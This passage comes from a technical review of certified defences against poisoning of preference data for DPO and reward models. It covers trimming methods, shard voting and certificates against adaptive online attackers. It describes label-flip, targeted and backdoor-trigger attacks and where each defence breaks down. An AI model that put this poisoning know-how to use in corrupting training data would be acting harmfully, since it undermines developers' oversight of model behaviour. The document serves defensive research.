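and pairs below the cutoff keep a weight of 1. The setting τ controls how gentle the method is. A τ near zero gives Trim-K, and a very large one gives ordinary DPO. In their main experiment, K is 48,000 and τ is 20,000, so the top-ranked pair keeps 9% of its weight, the pair at rank 24,000 keeps 30%, and the pair just inside the cutoff keeps nearly all of it. The total weight lost equals about 29,800 pairs, compared with 48,000 for Trim-K.

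Each method also has a regularised version, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between the weights and those of the reference policy. The penalty reduces the data's influence on the policy, whether the labels come from honest annotators or from the attacker.

### Clean bias and surviving attack effect

The error bound compares the defended run with ordinary DPO on clean labels. Its two parts are the clean bias, which is the change in the gradient from dropping or shrinking comparisons, and the surviving attack effect, which is the change from flipped labels still in the data.

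For Trim-K, let N be the number of comparisons and δ the highest impact score among those kept. At most K flips survive, and each shifts the sum of the gradients by at most δ. For every attack within the budget, the error in the average gradient is therefore at most

C + Kδ/(N − K)

where C is the largest clean bias anywhere in the region that training visits. Yang and colleagues also give a closed-form limit on C that needs only the scores. If S is the sum of the K highest scores, then

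C ≤ (Kδ + S)/N

The theorem shows that the bounded gradient errors don't accumulate during training. At every step, the distance between the defended run's weights and the clean run's weights is at most the gradient error divided by μ. Here μ is the curvature of the trimmed loss in its flattest direction, which measures how strongly training pulls the weights back after a disturbance. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of that distance.

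The theorem assumes a log-linear policy and training restricted to weights within a distance R of the reference weights. Both runs must start from the same weights and use the whole dataset at every step, with a step size of at most 1/β². The kept pairs must vary in every direction in which training moves the weights, since otherwise μ is zero. K must be at least the true number of flips.

The penalty raises the curvature from μ to μ + λ and adds up to λR to the clean bias. The new bound on the distance between the weights is therefore a weighted average of the old bound and R, so the penalty improves the guarantee only if the old bound was larger than R. Two runs that both stay within R of the same point can never be more than 2R apart, so an old bound larger than R gave the developer little information.

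### Ten comparisons and two flips

Suppose there are ten comparisons and a budget of two flips. One pair has an impact score of 2.0, another has 1.6, and the remaining eight have 0.5 each. Trim-K deletes the first two, which leaves δ = 0.5. The closed-form limit on the clean bias is (2 × 0.5 + 3.6)/10 = 0.46, and the limit on the surviving attack effect is 2 × 0.5/8 = 0.125. The total gradient error is therefore at most 0.585.

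Yang and colleagues do not compare this figure with the one for undefended DPO, so the comparison here is derived from their formulas. Undefended DPO has no clean bias, and the two worst flips shift its average gradient by at most 3.6/10 = 0.36, so in theory it has the better guarantee.

Other scores would give the same ordering. Written out in full, the closed-form bound for Trim-K is

S/N + Kδ/N + Kδ/(N − K)

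and the first term alone is the bound for undefended DPO. The other two terms can't be negative, so the closed form is never lower, and it is equal only when every kept pair has a score of zero. The closed-form bound for Soft-Trim-K has the same property.

The closed form is so high because it overstates the clean bias. The actual bias is K/N times the distance between the average clean gradient of the removed pairs and that of the kept pairs, so it is small when the two averages are similar in direction and length. The closed form is calculated as if the two groups' gradients pointed in opposite directions and each pair's gradient were as long as its full impact score. At the start of training, each gradient is only half that long.

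With the correct lengths, the average gradient at the start of training is at most 0.9 for the removed pairs and at most 0.25 for the kept pairs. If these two averages point in opposite directions, the clean bias is 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.23 and the total is 0.355, just below 0.36. If all ten feature differences point the same way, the bias is 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 and the total is 0.255. The theorem uses the largest bias in the whole training region, which is higher than the bias at the start. But if the differences all point the same way and every predicted preference stays between 40% and 60%, the total is at most 0.301. An attacker can achieve the 0.36 against undefended DPO in that case, so trimming reduces the worst gradient error.

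The order of Trim-K and undefended DPO can reverse again when the bound on gradients is converted into a bound on weights. When all the differences lie along one line, the curvature μ is proportional to the average squared score, which trimming cuts from 0.856 to 0.25. Dividing by the curvature makes the bound for Trim-K nearly three times the bound for undefended DPO.

The ranking of the same two methods can therefore reverse depending on which bound one computes and how tightly. A method may have a lower certificate because it is better or only because its proof is tighter. A developer who ranked methods by the closed-form bound would reject Trim-K for every dataset, including one in which it deletes every flipped label. Yang and colleagues say their theorem does not rank methods.

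### Results with 30% of labels flipped

Their main experiment uses 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flips 48,000 of them, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. The policy has 384 trainable weights on top of a small, frozen text encoder. It chooses among 100 candidate responses to each prompt rather than generating text.

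The flips were chosen in three ways. Random flipping picks pairs at random. The top-impact attack flips the pairs with the highest impact scores, the same pairs that Trim-K deletes. The targeted attack selects flips that move the policy as far from the reference as clean training would have, but in the opposite direction.

The table gives the average KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from clean labels, so lower is better. At a divergence of 0.018, the two policies' probabilities for any group of candidates differ by at most 9.5 percentage points on average. At 0.155, the limit is 28 points. In the column without an attack, the defender correctly sets K to zero.

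| Method | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The same number of label flips did seven times as much damage to undefended DPO when an attacker chose them as when they were random. Methods designed for random errors can increase the damage from a targeted attack. rDPO had the lowest divergence under random flips, at 0.010, and the highest under the targeted attack, at 1.079.

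Against the top-impact attack, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K cut it to 0.064. This is the best possible case for Trim-K, because it deletes every pair with a flipped label and leaves no attack effect. The remaining divergence is clean bias, and Yang and colleagues measured the same 0.018 when they ran Trim-K on clean data with K still set to 48,000.

The targeted attack puts only 42% of its flips among the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs. Trim-K deletes all of these pairs, which removes 20,232 flipped labels and 27,768 correct ones, and the share of flipped labels in the remaining data falls only from 30% to 25%. Losing so many informative clean pairs outweighed this gain, and Trim-K ended up further from the clean policy than DPO with no defence.

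Most of the protection against the targeted attack came from the penalty. Adding it to ordinary DPO lowered the divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296. Adding trimming as well lowered it a further 9%, to 0.1176, and soft trimming gave 0.1232. Two older methods designed for shifts in who supplies the preferences, WDPO and KLDPO, did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107. Without an attack, however, their divergences were 0.096 and 0.089, higher than the penalty's 0.069.

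None of the six methods in the table is best against both attacks. The penalty that protects Trim-K against the targeted attack raises its divergence under the top-impact attack from 0.018 to 0.080. A developer who expects the top-impact attack would leave the penalty out, but an attacker who knows about the trimming has an obvious reason to use the targeted attack instead.

All these figures measure distance from the clean DPO policy, not response quality. A policy could move away from the clean one without getting worse, particularly if the original Reddit labels contain errors.

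The experiment also shows how loose the theorem's bound is at this scale. Yang and colleagues do not calculate this, but their settings allow a rough estimate. Curvature in the flattest of 384 directions can't exceed the average over all of them, so μ is at most δ²/1,536 if the kept pairs vary in every direction. The surviving attack effect is 0.43δ, and δ is at most 2, so the theorem's upper bound on the distance between the weights is at least 329. The distance Yang and colleagues measured for Trim-K under the top-impact attack was 8.25. A training region of radius 30 would contain the end points of both runs, and that alone limits the distance to 60. The measurements support Trim-K against this attack, but the certificate adds almost nothing to that evidence.

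### Clean cost and small attacks

If the defender sets K to zero, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K are identical to DPO. When the defender set K to 48,000 to prepare for an attack but the data was clean, the penalty was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. Yang and colleagues also compared the regularised Trim-K, which deletes pairs by impact score, with a version that deletes the same number at random. Random deletion kept the policy closer to the clean policy when the data was clean or the flips were random, but deletion by impact score kept it closer under both deliberate attacks.

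The tests of smaller targeted attacks used 6,000 training comparisons from each of three datasets: Stanford Human Preferences, the data of Bai and colleagues, and UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated preferences. Each cell shows the divergence for undefended DPO first, then for Trim-K with the penalty. These divergences compare only two responses per prompt, so they are on a different scale from those in the previous table.

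| Labels flipped | Stanford Human Preferences | Bai and colleagues' data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

When the attacker flipped 5% of labels, the defence moved the policy at least twice as far from the clean one as the attack did. The defence started to help at around 10% on Stanford Human Preferences and somewhere between 10% and 20% on the other two datasets. The 5% attack also fell well short of its goal, leaving about two thirds of the gradient at the target uncancelled, compared with 10% to 17% when the attacker could flip 30% of labels. That fits the lower bounds on flip counts, although a better choice of flips might have cancelled more of the gradient.

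Without the penalty, both Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K did worse than undefended DPO on all three datasets under the larger targeted attacks (20% and 30%). At 30%, DPO with the penalty alone had divergences of 0.043, 0.072 and 0.032. Deleting the high-impact pairs as well improved these by at most 0.004.

### Setting K wrongly

A real defender has to guess K. To test how much the guess matters, Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack on 20% of labels and varied the assumed budget from zero to 32%. For Trim-K without the penalty, a higher assumed budget generally gave worse results. The divergence rose from 0.074 with no trimming to 0.089 with a budget of 32% on Stanford Human Preferences, and from 0.082 to 0.110 on the data of Bai and colleagues. With the penalty, the assumed budget had little effect. The divergence fell from 0.039 to 0.036 on the first dataset and stayed at about 0.063 on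 the second.

They then chose the K for each run that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out prompts. A defender could not do this, because it requires the clean policy. Even with this advantage, only 15 of the 36 chosen budgets were at or above the true 20%. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was zero in eight of nine runs. The theorem's guarantee holds only if K is at least as large as the attack, so a developer who tuned K for the best measured result would usually have lost it.

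### Policies that are not log-linear

The approach depends on each flip having a fixed effect. In a neural network, the features change during training, so the effect of a flip changes too, and a ranking computed at the start becomes outdated. The loss also has no guaranteed curvature, so a bound on the change in the gradient no longer gives a bound on the change in the weights.

Yang and colleagues also tried the methods on a small network with eight hidden units, trained on frozen text features under a 30% targeted attack. The results followed the same pattern as in the log-linear experiment. The divergence was 0.213 for undefended DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recomputing the impact scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106. Trim-K did more harm on unattacked data than in the log-linear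 experiment, at 0.049 with a 30% budget. These figures are averages over three runs of a very small model, and no theorem covers them.

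## Arbitrary tampering with preference data: voting across separately trained models

Trim-K and its variants deal only with flipped labels. Someone who can edit the dataset can also insert invented comparisons, delete genuine ones, or rewrite the prompt and responses of an existing one. The effect of one such example on a neural network is hard to predict, so another kind of defence limits how many models each example can affect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) train many image classifiers on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting. Their guarantee holds for any network, as long as training on the same data always produces the same model.

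### The vote and its proof

For a reward model, the developer would first sort the comparisons into S groups, called shards, using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number. Each comparison's shard would depend only on the comparison itself. If it depended on the comparison's place in the file, one insertion at the top could move every later comparison to a different shard. The developer would then train one model on each shard, with a fixed data order and random seed. Given a new pair of responses, each model would vote for the one it scores higher.

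Suppose 20 models vote 15 to 5 for response A over response B. An attacker who inserts or deletes one comparison alters one shard. The other 19 models train on the same data as before, so they are identical and vote the same way. At worst, the model trained on the altered shard switches from A to B, which cuts A's lead by two votes. After four such switches, A still leads 11 to 9, but a fifth makes a tie, so the certificate covers four changes.

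The general proof is the same count. If A has a votes and B has b, then k changes leave A with at least a − k votes and B with at most b + k. A still wins if

a − b > 2k

A fixed rule for breaking ties can add one more change when the tie would go to A.

Levine and Feizi count a rewritten example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may be assigned to a different shard. A certificate for four changes therefore covers four inserted comparisons but only two rewritten ones. A developer can make a flipped label count as one change by leaving the label out of the hash, so that the flipped comparison stays in its shard.

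The certificate also extends to backdoors, in which an attacker plants a behaviour during training and sets it off later with a trigger phrase. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, the certificate holds here only if the trigger has no effect on models trained without the poisoned data. The models then vote on the prompt with the trigger included, and the count is the same.

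### Stable text, one token at a time

Ghitu and Wicker apply this vote to text from policies trained with DPO, not to a separate reward model. Besides OLMo-1B, they tested Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B, again training 20 copies of each on shards of HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' dataset of comparisons. After each vote, all the copies continue from the winning token.

A change to one token affects every later vote, so the certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine tokens are unchanged. The stability certificate for a passage is therefore the smallest certificate among its tokens. If the attacker's budget is below that minimum, the first token can't change. The second vote then follows the same text as before, so the second token can't change either, and so on to the end of the passage.

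With 20 copies, the largest possible lead is 20 votes, so no certificate can exceed nine changes, and a certificate of nine requires a unanimous vote. All 20 copies of OLMo-1B therefore agreed on the first token for the 45.5% of prompts that had a certificate of nine. The share of such prompts was 22.5% for Qwen1.5-4B and 9.6% for Gemma2-2B.

The table shows the average number of tokens from the start of a response that no attack within the budget can change. The first figure in each cell is for the plain vote, and the second is for a run-off in which every copy chooses between the two leading tokens.

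| Model | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6.1 / 8.1 | 2.8 / 6.6 | 1.4 / 3.7 | 0.7 / 1.9 | 0.5 / 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.8 / 8.3 | 2.6 / 5.9 | 1.3 / 3.2 | 0.6 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 6.3 / 8.0 | 3.5 / 7.7 | 2.1 / 4.5 | 1.2 / 2.7 | 0.5 / 1.3 |

Even against a single change, the guarantee usually doesn't extend past the first eight tokens of a response. Those tokens can matter a lot, since many attacks on deployed models work by replacing a first word like "Sorry" with "Sure".

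### Ruling out a particular output

Suppose ten copies vote for "Sorry" as the first token, nine for "Unfortunately" and one for "Sure". A single change can put "Unfortunately" in front, so the stability certificate is zero, although both words begin a refusal. Putting "Sure" in front takes more changes. Five changes give it at most six votes and leave at least 14 for the other two words, so one of them still has at least seven. Six changes can produce a tie, so the certificate against "Sure" is five.

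Targeted partition aggregation, Ghitu and Wicker's method for validity certificates, does this calculation for any list of votes. It follows the strategy that requires the attacker to change the fewest votes. The attacker takes votes from the leader until it ties with the runner-up, then from both until they tie with the third option, and so on, giving each vote taken to the target.

To test the method on whole sentences, Ghitu and Wicker used one response from each HH-RLHF pair as the harmful target. At each position, they supplied the target's text up to that point and checked whether an attacker could make the copies produce the target's next token. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the average number of tokens before an attack could produce the harmful sequence. The second comes from collective certification, explained below.

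| Model | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 20.8 / 26.1 | 19.7 / 25.6 | 19.3 / 25.0 | 14.7 / 24.2 | 9.2 / 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 20.5 / 25.6 | 19.1 / 24.9 | 18.5 / 24.3 | 13.1 / 23.2 | 8.2 / 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 25.4 / 26.6 | 23.9 / 25.9 | 21.8 / 24.9 | 14.7 / 23.6 | 8.6 / 21.2 |

These horizons are several times longer than the stability horizons, but each applies to only one exact string. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions in the output will accept any wording, and a certificate against one wording does not rule out the others. The method suits outputs that come from a short list, such as calls to software tools, because the developer can list every harmful option.

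### Certifying many prompts together

An individual certificate is computed as if the attacker uses the whole budget on one prompt. An attacker who wants to change many answers has to do it with a single poisoned dataset, and the best shards to poison for one prompt may be useless for another.

Suppose three models, each trained on its own shard, vote on three prompts, and a different model is outvoted two to one on each. Altering one shard can reverse any given result, so no prompt has a certificate for even one altered shard. But the altered shard's model was already outvoted on one prompt, so changing its vote there cannot reverse that result, and at least one of the three results survives.

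Collective certification finds the choice of shards that changes the most answers and guarantees that the rest stay the same. Ghitu and Wicker solve this as an integer program over batches of 100 prompts. On OLMo-1B with nine changes, it raised the share of prompts with a valid first token from 54.8% to 99.0%. The higher figure is a guarantee about the batch as a whole and doesn't identify which prompts are safe, so the lower figure is the relevant one for an attack on a particular question.

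Collective certification raised the share of prompts with a stable first token by at most about nine percentage points. With nine changes, the share was slightly lower than with individual certificates on Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. That can't happen when both methods use the same votes, so the runs presumably used different prompts or sampled different tokens.

### The clean cost of small shards

Ghitu and Wicker trained each model in the ensemble on a twentieth of the data for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 steps for a single model trained on all of it. They don't report how much worse the ensemble's answers are when nobody has tampered with the data.

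One of their observations suggests that it could be substantial. When the copies voted on five-token phrases, later phrases in a response had stronger certificates than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker read the responses and found that many had collapsed into stock refusals, which they attribute partly to the small amount of data in each shard. Twenty models that all refuse in the same words agree unanimously, so part of the certified stability may come from useless answers.

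They do report accuracy for their other main experiment, on software tools. They divided 50,000 examples of tool calls into 500 shards of 100, fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each by imitation instead of preferences, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. The vote picked the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. They don't report results for a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data and voting when nothing has been tampered with.

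The median certificate in this test was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset, which is about the most that 500 shards allow. The certificate counts a switch to any other valid tool call as harmful. The vote chose the wrong tool in a third of cases, so in those cases the certificate guarantees that an attacker can't change the answer to the right one.

The vote is also slow. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, against 0.3 seconds for one model. Running the copies in parallel on enough hardware would remove the delay but not reduce the amount of computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the copies can share the rest, made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

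### Nine changes in 160,800 comparisons

The version of HH-RLHF that Kusaka and colleagues attacked has 160,800 comparisons, so nine changes would affect 0.0056% of it. Published attacks typically change far more. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the features inside reward models, cites one that flipped 0.3% of labels, which would be about 480 comparisons here. A certificate for nine changes protects against a very careful attacker with a few chances to submit data, but not against one who controls a busy annotator's account.

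Certifying 482 changes would take at least 965 shards, each with about 167 comparisons, and would need all 965 models to agree. Whether that is feasible depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the shards shrink. If a share p of the models votes for the right response, the certificate is roughly

S × (p − ½)

The certificate is about 5 with 20 shards at 75% agreement, and about 20 with 200 shards at 60%. But if 2,000 tiny shards leave the models barely better than guessing, at 50.5%, the certificate falls to about 10.

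Levine and Feizi's image classifiers show both effects. The median certificate below is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
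| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 20 examples per model give a useful vote, so more shards give a larger certificate. On photographs, increasing the number of shards from 50 to 250 reduced accuracy by 14.5 points and made the certificate smaller. With 1,000 shards, the vote classified fewer than half of the images correctly even without an attack, so no median certificate exists.

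Preference data probably lies between these cases. Extensive pretraining lets language models learn from few examples, which favours small shards, but annotators often disagree about which response is better, and averaging out that disagreement takes more examples per shard. The attacker must also be unable to tamper with pretraining, since all the copies share it and the certificates cover only the preference data.

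*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate in a dataset of N grows only in proportion to N/n. Voting with the most data-efficient learner would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence. If a reward model needed 8,000 comparisons to be useful, a dataset of 160,800 would allow about 20 shards and so at most nine certified changes. If it needed only 400, the dataset would allow about 400 shards and nearly 200 certified changes. The conjecture is unproved, but it suggests that learning from fewer comparisons would help more than improving the voting method.

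Finite Aggregation, the method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), improves the certificates by splitting the data more finely and giving each piece to several models. An altered example then reaches more than one model, but the overlap between models limits the combined effect of altered examples.

### What carries over to a reward model

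Ghitu and Wicker's percentages and token horizons don't apply to a separate reward model, because they come from 20 language models voting on tokens. The counting proof still applies, without most of the complications. Each pair of responses needs only one vote, so there is no chain of tokens to certify. With two options, a run-off changes nothing, and the targeted certificate is the same as the ordinary one. Each reward model also processes the text only once, so 20 or even 100 of them are less of a burden than 20 language models voting on every token.

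Best-of-N sampling chooses among more than two responses, so the targeted certificate becomes useful again. If each reward model votes for the response it scores highest out of 16, the certificate gives the number of training examples an attacker would have to change before a particular bad response could win.

Policy training needs scores rather than votes, so the developer could use a middle score from the models. Suppose each of 20 reward models scores a response by how much better it is than a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, which makes the models' scores comparable, and the developer uses the tenth-lowest score. If an attacker alters four shards, the result must still lie between the sixth-lowest and fourteenth-lowest of the original scores. This gives each result a certified range, which is narrow when the models agree.

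Certifying a range for every score does not certify the policy, because the attacker can move thousands of scores within their ranges at once, and a policy trained on them may behave quite differently. To certify the policy by voting, a developer would have to train a separate reward model and policy for each shard, then let the policies vote as Ghitu and Wicker do.

Researchers applied partitioning to policies before they applied it to language models. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides recorded sequences of actions among several learners, trains a policy on each share and has the policies vote on every action. One of its certificates guarantees that the action in a given state won't change, and another gives a lower bound on the total reward. To compute this bound, COPA works out which actions an attacker could cause in each state and searches through the sequences that could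 follow. The paper also reports that pooling votes from neighbouring time steps can strengthen the certificates, because a good action often remains good for several steps.

A lower limit on total reward is closer to what a developer wants than a guarantee that nothing will change. But it requires a known reward for every outcome, and language-model developers train reward models because no such measure exists.

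### Bounding every model an attacker could produce

The main alternative to voting keeps a single model and calculates how far an attacker could have moved its parameters. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each parameter, which start out equal. At every training step, the method bounds the average gradient for any parameters within the current ranges and n tampered examples in the batch, then widens the ranges to match. After training, it bounds the model's output over all parameters within the final ranges. A reward model's ordering of two responses would be certified if the gap between their scores kept the same sign for all those parameters.

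Bounding the effect of arbitrary tampering requires one change to ordinary training, a cap on the gradient from each example. Suppose a batch has 100 examples and the cap limits each gradient to between −1 and 1. An attacker who can replace two examples can shift the average gradient by at most 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.1, the range of values each parameter could take grows by 0.004 in either direction at the first step. Later steps add more, because the gradient then also depends on where each parameter lies in its range.

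The ranges soon become wider than any real attack could make them. The method assumes the worst for every parameter at once, even if the attacker would have to tamper with different examples for different parameters. It also allows n tampered examples in each batch, rather than n in the whole dataset. Sosnin and colleagues say that informative results often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds are looser for deeper networks and for problems with many classes.

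On handwritten digits with flipped labels, a vote of 3,000 models had higher certified accuracy than the method at every attack size. The method's appeal is that it needs less computation. Each training step took between 1.3 and 9.6 times as long as in ordinary training, depending on the task, and prediction requires only one model.

Their test on retinal scans is the most relevant to reward models, because they trained only the final dense layer of a network that had already learned useful features. Half of each batch of 6,000 scans showed a condition that was new to the network, and the attacker could mislabel only those. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of those with the new condition. This method tolerates tampering with a far larger share of the data than the 20-shard vote does, but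 its threat model here is much narrower. The guarantees were weaker when the attacker could alter images and labels without limit.

This approach would suit a reward model fairly well if only the last layer were trained, on frozen language-model features, because choosing between two responses is a two-class problem. The largest network in these experiments, which steers a car from camera images, is tiny compared with a language model, so there is no evidence yet that the bounds would stay useful if the whole reward model were trained.

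In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute tighter ranges using optimisation that takes more computation, and suggest combining the approach with voting. The counting proof assumes that one altered example can take over a shard's model, which is usually too pessimistic. If a developer could show that every model in the 15 to 5 vote keeps its preference unless at least four examples in its shard change, the attacker would need 20 changes instead of five to force a tie, and the certificate would rise from four to 19. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) pursues this idea for flipped labels, using each network's internal details to calculate how much tampering an ensemble can withstand.

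## Attackers who adapt while the reward model is being updated

Someone who rates responses for a deployed assistant can submit one misleading rating, see how the assistant changes after the next update, and choose the next rating accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first general method for certifying a learner against this kind of attack.

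In this threat model, feedback arrives one item at a time and the learner updates its parameters after each item. Each item comes from the attacker with the same probability e, as it would if a few hostile users were scattered through a large population. The attacker knows the current parameters and everything that has happened so far, and can submit any item within a stated size limit, but can't choose when to submit one.

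### Why a one-off certificate does not carry over

The 20-model vote had certificates for up to nine altered examples, whatever they contained. An attacker who chose the nine one at a time would not defeat the certificate if the rest of the dataset stayed the same. But with live feedback, the number of altered examples keeps growing. If the attacker supplies 5% of items, the tenth altered example arrives after 200 items on average.

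The honest data can change too. Annotators compare responses from a policy trained partly on earlier feedback, so one bad item in the first week can affect which comparisons people see in the second. The vote's proof requires each altered example to affect only one shard, but here it could affect all of them. The parameter ranges that Sosnin and colleagues compute tend to widen with every update, which is a problem when updates continue indefinitely.

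Experiments on learners simpler than reward models suggest that timing matters. The attacks in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) did significantly better than attacks that ignored the order in which data arrived. In *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019), attackers who had to learn about the data as they went did nearly as well as one who knew its distribution in advance.

### Estimating a mean

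The simplest case in Bose and colleagues' paper is a learner that estimates an average. After each item, it sets

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × item

where η is the learning rate. Suppose honest items have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, η is 0.1, and 5% of items come from an attacker who always submits the number 10. The average item is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the estimate settles around 0.5. It also fluctuates, since each false item raises it by almost 1 and honest items then pull it back. The mean squared error is 0.55, compared with 0.05 when there is no attacker.

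If false items must lie within 10 units of the true mean, adapting can't push the average estimate past 0.5, because the estimate is a weighted sum of the items. But adapting can raise the squared error. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the estimate is, by chance, −0.3. Submitting 10 moves it to 0.73, while submitting −10 moves it to −1.27, which makes the squared error about three times as large as submitting 10 would. The attacker's best strategy is to push the estimate further in whichever direction it has already gone.

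Adapting gives the attacker only a modest gain in this example. The method described below shows that no strategy can raise the long-run squared error above 0.71, which is 30% more than the fixed false point achieves. Adapting can matter more when the learner estimates many numbers at once, because random noise will always have pushed the estimate in some direction that the attacker can follow. With 20 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the error is 1.05 without an attack and 1.50 with a fixed false point 10 units away. The upper bound for an adaptive attacker is 1.92, so adapting could nearly double the error that the attack adds.

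### An upper bound without finding the best attack

Bose and colleagues treat the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices with uncertain results. The state is the learner's current parameters θ, and the action is the item the attacker will submit if the next turn is theirs. The attacker's payoff, which they try to maximize, is a loss ℓ(θ) such as the squared error. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance, so the attacker can choose the best action from the current parameters alone.

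Under mild conditions, any such strategy leads to a steady state, in which one more update leaves the distribution of the parameters unchanged. The attacker wants the steady state with the highest average loss. Finding it is a linear programme, meaning that the goal and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, which are the probabilities of each combination of parameters and submitted item. There are infinitely many unknowns, so nobody can solve the programme directly.

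Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem whose feasible solutions give limits on the first. To use it here, choose any function λ(θ) and let B be the largest value of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all allowed parameters and false items, where θ′ stands for the parameters after the next update and E for the average over chance. The long-run average loss can't exceed B.

The proof starts from the definition of B, which implies that the loss at each step is at most B + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]. When these limits are added up over many steps, all the λ terms cancel except the first and last. Dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible, provided that λ stays bounded on average. The resulting bound is valid for any such λ, though a badly chosen one makes it loose.

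For the one-dimensional mean, let D be the error in the estimate and choose λ = 7.3D². With the worst false item, the expression becomes

−0.387D² + 0.657|D| + 0.434

which never exceeds 0.713. That is the limit of 0.71 given above. Choosing 10D² instead gives 0.82, which is also valid but less useful. Bose and colleagues search over all quadratic functions for the one with the lowest bound.

### Choosing settings with b + κc

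The certificate depends on the learner's settings, so a developer can use it to choose them. Bose and colleagues minimise

b + κc

where b is the long-run loss on clean data, c is the certified loss under attack, and κ (kappa) sets how much the certified loss counts. Suppose one setting has b = 0.50 and c = 0.95, and a more cautious one has b = 0.58 and c = 0.75. The cautious setting costs 0.08 in clean loss and saves 0.20 in certified loss, so the rule selects it when κ is above 0.4. Bose and colleagues tune κ on held-out data, though a developer could also read it as the odds of an attack multiplied by its severity.

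Calculating b and c requires knowing what honest data looks like, which a developer may not know before the data arrives. Bose and colleagues therefore average the objective over related datasets. For example, they chose settings for telling handwritten 1s from 7s by using other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9.

The objective doesn't account for the time needed to reach the steady state, because b and c both describe the steady state itself. In the mean example, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 improves b from 0.053 to 0.005 and c from 0.71 to 0.30, but halving an initial error then takes 69 honest items instead of seven. A developer who needs the reward model to keep up with changing preferences therefore has to set a minimum learning rate separately.

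For mean estimation, Bose and colleagues also tried adding random noise to every update as a defence, and they report that it did much better than no defence. This is hard to reconcile with their formulas, in which every term that contains the noise increases both the clean loss and the certified loss. The rule as printed would therefore always set the noise to zero. The attacker also sees the estimate after the noise is added, so the noise doesn't conceal the estimate. The reported gain may come from how they simulated the attacker, and it is weak evidence for noise as a defence.

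### The HelpSteer experiment

The test closest to a real reward model uses HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses scored from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Bose and colleagues passed each prompt and response through BERT, an older pretrained language model, and reduced its output to 30 numbers plus a constant. They kept these features fixed and trained only a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

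They rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. Let z be a response's features multiplied by its rescaled score, and let θ be the weights. The learner minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − θ·z), plus a regularisation penalty of strength σ that pulls the weights towards zero. Each update is

θ ← (1 − ση)θ + ηz

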